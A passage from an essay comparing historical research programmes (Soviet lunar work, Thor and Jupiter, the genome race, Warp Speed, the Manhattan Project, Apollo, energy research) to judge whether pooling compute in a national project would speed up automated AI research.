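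The Soviet state also paid for its entire Moon programme, but rival design bureaus did the work. In August 1964 the leadership told Sergei Korolev's bureau to land a cosmonaut on the Moon and Vladimir Chelomei's to fly cosmonauts around it. Chelomei later proposed his own giant rocket for the landing. Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines, quarrelled with Korolev over fuels and refused to build the engines Korolev wanted. Korolev turned to a bureau that designed aircraft engines, and his N1 rocket had 30 engines in its first stage, compared with five in the Saturn V's. All four of the N1's test launches failed between February 1969 and November 1972.

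The circumlunar effort went better after the leadership combined the two bureaus' work. From late 1965, the plan was to launch a spacecraft designed by Korolev's bureau on Chelomei's Proton rocket. In September 1968, the combination carried tortoises around the Moon and back, three months before the crew of Apollo 8 orbited it. Chelomei's bureau had therefore produced a valuable rocket, which kept flying for decades.

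The late start is enough to explain the Soviet defeat, even without the rivalry. President Kennedy announced the American goal in May 1961, a little over three years before the Soviet decree. If the Soviet programme had moved as fast as Apollo after the decree, it would have reached the Moon in late 1972. It also had less money by most estimates, and Korolev died in January 1966. Its engineers never built a stand to test the N1's complete first stage, so they could find its faults only by launching it.

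### Two missiles for one customer

In November 1955 the US Defense Department approved two missiles for the same job. The Army developed Jupiter and the Air Force developed Thor, both with a range of about 1,500 nautical miles. Each service wanted control of the new weapons and thought its own team was better suited to build them. The projects overlapped partly, since one company, Rocketdyne, made very similar engines for both.

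The Army's Jupiter missile made its first successful long-range flight on 31 May 1957, and Thor made its first on 20 September. If the government had approved only Thor, the first success would have come less than four months later. If it had approved only Jupiter, the first success would have come no later, unless rivalry with Thor had made the Army work faster. The second missile therefore served mainly as insurance against the failure of the first.

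Nelson's argument for parallel development depends on dropping the weaker design. Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, had the authority to cancel either the Air Force's Thor missile or the Army's Jupiter. In November 1956 he decided that the Air Force would operate whichever missiles entered service, which left the Army developing a weapon it couldn't use. But after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the government ordered both into production. It placed 60 Thors in Britain and 45 Jupiters in Italy and Turkey, and withdrew them all in 1963. Putting one person in charge of both projects therefore helps only if that person is willing to cancel one of them.

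### The genome and the vaccines

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the full sequence of human DNA by 2005. About 20 centres in six countries eventually contributed. Levin and Maas say it took 13 years and cost $400 million a year in 2020 dollars. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and a maker of sequencing machines announced a company, later called Celera, that would sequence the genome in three years for about $300 million. The public project mostly mapped large pieces of DNA first and then sequenced each one. Celera broke the whole genome into small fragments and relied on computers to reassemble them.

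The public project then moved much faster. It brought forward its target for a rough draft, and the two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000. The public project finished its more complete version in April 2003, two years ahead of the original plan. Most of this work duplicated the other side's. Findings also flowed mainly from the public project to Celera, which could use the data the public centres released daily but kept its own data back.

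Two other changes at about the same time weaken this as evidence that rivalry speeds up research. Faster sequencing machines came on the market, and both sides bought them from the same manufacturer. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that paid for much of the public work, also raised its contribution within days of Venter's announcement. The increase may itself have been a response to competition. If so, rivalry increased the total resources as well as how much scientists did with them, and we can't separate the two effects.

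Operation Warp Speed is a better example of a portfolio. The US government launched it in May 2020 to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, and had committed roughly $18 billion to it by the end of that year. It supported six vaccines, two of each of three types. The companies remained rivals, but the government coordinated their clinical trials, gave them priority for scarce supplies, and paid for large-scale manufacturing before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Companies normally wait for trial results before taking that risk.

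US regulators authorised two vaccines in December 2020, 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Both used messenger RNA, and a third, of a different type, followed in February. The other three came much later or never reached American patients. Pfizer, whose vaccine came first, had taken no government money for development, although the government had placed a $1.95 billion advance order. Moderna, whose vaccine was authorised a week later, relied heavily on government funding. Much of the speed also came from earlier research on messenger RNA and related coronaviruses. Because the virus was spreading so widely, the trials quickly recorded enough infections for researchers to tell whether a vaccine worked.

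### Pooled money and separate teams

Each of these could count as one project or several, depending on whether we look at who funded it, who could stop an approach, or who did the work. The table shows these three separately.

| Case | Main source of money | Who could drop an approach | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | US government | Groves and his committee | Universities and companies |
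| German uranium research | German government | Army Ordnance, then a civilian agency | Several research groups |
| Apollo | US government | NASA | NASA centres and companies |
| Soviet lunar programmes | Soviet government | Political leaders | Rival design bureaus |
| Jupiter and Thor | US government | Secretary of Defense | Army and Air Force teams |
| Human genome | Governments and a charity, or Celera's investors | Nobody could for both sides | Public centres and one company |
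| Warp Speed | US government and companies | The government, for what it funded | Rival companies |

In six of the seven cases, one government provided at least a large part of the money, and in all seven more than one organisation did the work. The usual arrangement was therefore pooled funding with parallel approaches, so "one project" and "several" partly overlap as options. The replication argument supports this arrangement, and the Manhattan Project is a fairly good example of it working.

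However, pooled funding doesn't distinguish the successful projects from the failed ones. The Soviet government paid for all of its lunar work but could not get its best engine designer and its best-known rocket designer to work together. It seems to matter more whether someone had the authority to compare the approaches, move resources between them and enforce the decision. Groves did this in 1942, but the Defense Department did not after Sputnik. We should be careful with this explanation, though, because it is easy to call a decision firm when the project succeeded and meddling when it failed.

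### Budgets, wartime and famous successes

These comparisons are hard to interpret because none of the historical pairs had equal budgets, while the question here is how to divide a fixed total of AI compute. The Manhattan Project had far more money than the German work, and its own budget had grown enormously from very little in 1940. Merging AI labs would mostly rearrange resources that the labs already use for the same purpose, so the Manhattan Project's speed is weak evidence of what a merger would add.

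War also gave Groves powers that a peacetime project would lack. The Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind magnets because copper was scarce, and by the end of the war the Oak Ridge site used a seventh of the country's electricity. Families living on that land had to leave within weeks. Gosling observes that secrecy let Groves make decisions with little regard for normal politics. According to the Congressional Research Service, the leaders of Congress gave him essentially a blank cheque in February 1944 while knowing almost nothing about the project. DuPont agreed to work for its costs plus one dollar. A national AI project could need as much electricity and land, but its leaders might have to argue for them in public and in court.

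Germany was fighting the same war, so urgency alone can't explain the difference between the American and German bomb projects. German leaders at first expected to win quickly, and later needed weapons too soon to wait for a bomb. American leaders feared that Germany was ahead and thought the war might last long enough for a bomb to matter.

A third problem is that people remember the projects that worked. The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with federal research on energy technology. That research grew rapidly after the 1973 oil crisis, and many people regard it as less successful.

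| Programme | Total, 2008 dollars | Average per year | Share of GDP in the peak year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $22 billion | $4 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $98 billion | $7 billion | 0.4% |
| Energy technology, 1975–80 | $40 billion | $7 billion | 0.1% |
| Energy technology, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | $3 billion | 0.1% |

In the late 1970s the energy programmes spent as much per year as Apollo had. One of them, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, supported large projects that industry thought too uncertain, and closed in 1986 after oil prices fell. The Congressional Research Service attributes part of the difference in results to the programmes' goals. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single, clear goal, and the government was the only customer. Energy research had to produce technology that was clean, varied and cheap enough for private buyers, and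 these goals sometimes conflicted.

A national AI project could resemble either kind. Automating AI research as soon as possible is a fairly clear goal, and the government could be the only customer. But if ministers also wanted the project to help hospitals, protect jobs and sell its models abroad, it would look more like the energy programmes, and some of its chips would go to work that didn't speed up research.

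### When large sums buy speed

Funding can also come too early to help. Levin and Maas point out that the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew what to spend it on. By 1942, physicists had identified parts of the problem that engineers could work on, such as enrichment and metallurgy. Levin and Maas use the term "runway" for this stage, when large sums start to help.

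One AI project has already started too early for a concentrated effort to succeed. From 1983 to 1993, DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which pursued what people would now call AGI. Levin and Maas conclude that DARPA had a very primitive understanding of the problem and misjudged how close it was to solving it.

One account lists several signs that a field is ready for a concentrated project. Researchers know the sub-problems and can estimate how results depend on each input. Progress depends more on equipment than on rare talent. Researchers have other approaches to try if one fails, and tests give results quickly. The 2020 vaccine trials gave unusually quick feedback for medicine, whereas engineers on the N1, a Soviet moon rocket, waited two years between their second and third launches.

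AI research now meets some of these conditions. Scaling laws predict fairly well how a model's loss falls with training compute, but there is no equally good formula for how research speed depends on compute. Small experiments produce results quickly, but frontier runs can take months. Of these conditions, automation would change the dependence on talent the most. Levin and Maas wrote in 2020 that hiring twice as many researchers with doctorates doesn't reliably produce twice as many theoretical advances. If AI running on chips can do the researchers' work, a government can buy research labour the way it buys equipment.

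Levin and Maas also judge a field's readiness by what its labs spend, so they took AI's small budgets in 2020 as evidence against its readiness. They calculated that a project on the scale of Apollo or the Manhattan Project would cost 0.4% of US GDP, or about $80 billion a year, which they thought private companies effectively couldn't spend. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, about half that annual rate. By their reasoning, investors now believe that large sums can buy progress. Private companies are also already spending on a scale that once required a government, so a national project would add less new money.

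### The Manhattan comparison in AI policy

American officials have compared AI development to the Manhattan Project since at least 2024. That year, a congressional advisory commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). In February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She grants that they draw useful attention to the danger of giving single individuals enormous responsibility, but she cites the objection that nothing in the nuclear world resembles releasing a powerful general-purpose system for the public to use and improve. Her concern is mainly safety, but the same difference affects the speed of development. AI companies earn revenue from their products and reveal their progress through them, while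 the Manhattan Project had no customers and did neither.

In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues that AI differs from the Manhattan Project mainly in who pays for it. He says private greed and financial engineering drive AI, and repeats a colleague's remark that ending the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, mostly built new plants on land the government had bought. A government that wanted to pool AI compute would have to take over or lease chips that companies already own, and the negotiations and lawsuits could use up some of the time pooling was meant to save.

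The Genesis Mission, the current American programme with the strongest claim to be called a national AI effort, doesn't pool compute in one project. The Energy Department leads the programme, which uses AI to speed up scientific research. The White House has linked it directly to the Manhattan Project, according to Tooze's Chinese-language column in Caixin, *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project", 2026). Federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to 278 projects chosen from more than 5,000 applications, an average of about $18 million each (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). The total is roughly half of what Anthropic spent on compute in a single quarter. In how it organises research, the mission looks more like an ordinary grant programme with a common theme than like the Manhattan Project.

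### A resource that does the research

In all of these cases, the scarce resource was separate from the researchers. More uranium gave physicists more material for experiments but did not increase their number. In early 1943, DuPont wanted the Chicago laboratory to run a trial plutonium plant at Oak Ridge, and the laboratory's director, Arthur Compton, objected that he did not have enough technical staff. Groves could get silver from the Treasury within months, but he could not get a few hundred more nuclear chemists on request. Sequencing machines came somewhat closer to doing research because they replaced a great deal of laboratory work, but people still decided what to sequence and designed the next machines.

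Once AI research is automated, the pooled chips would also run the AI researchers, and a project with more chips could train better researchers. The historical cases contain nothing like this, so we can't use them to estimate the compute elasticity or predict whether a lead will compound. They are more useful for decisions that people will still make, such as which team gets the chips and when to drop an approach that isn't working.
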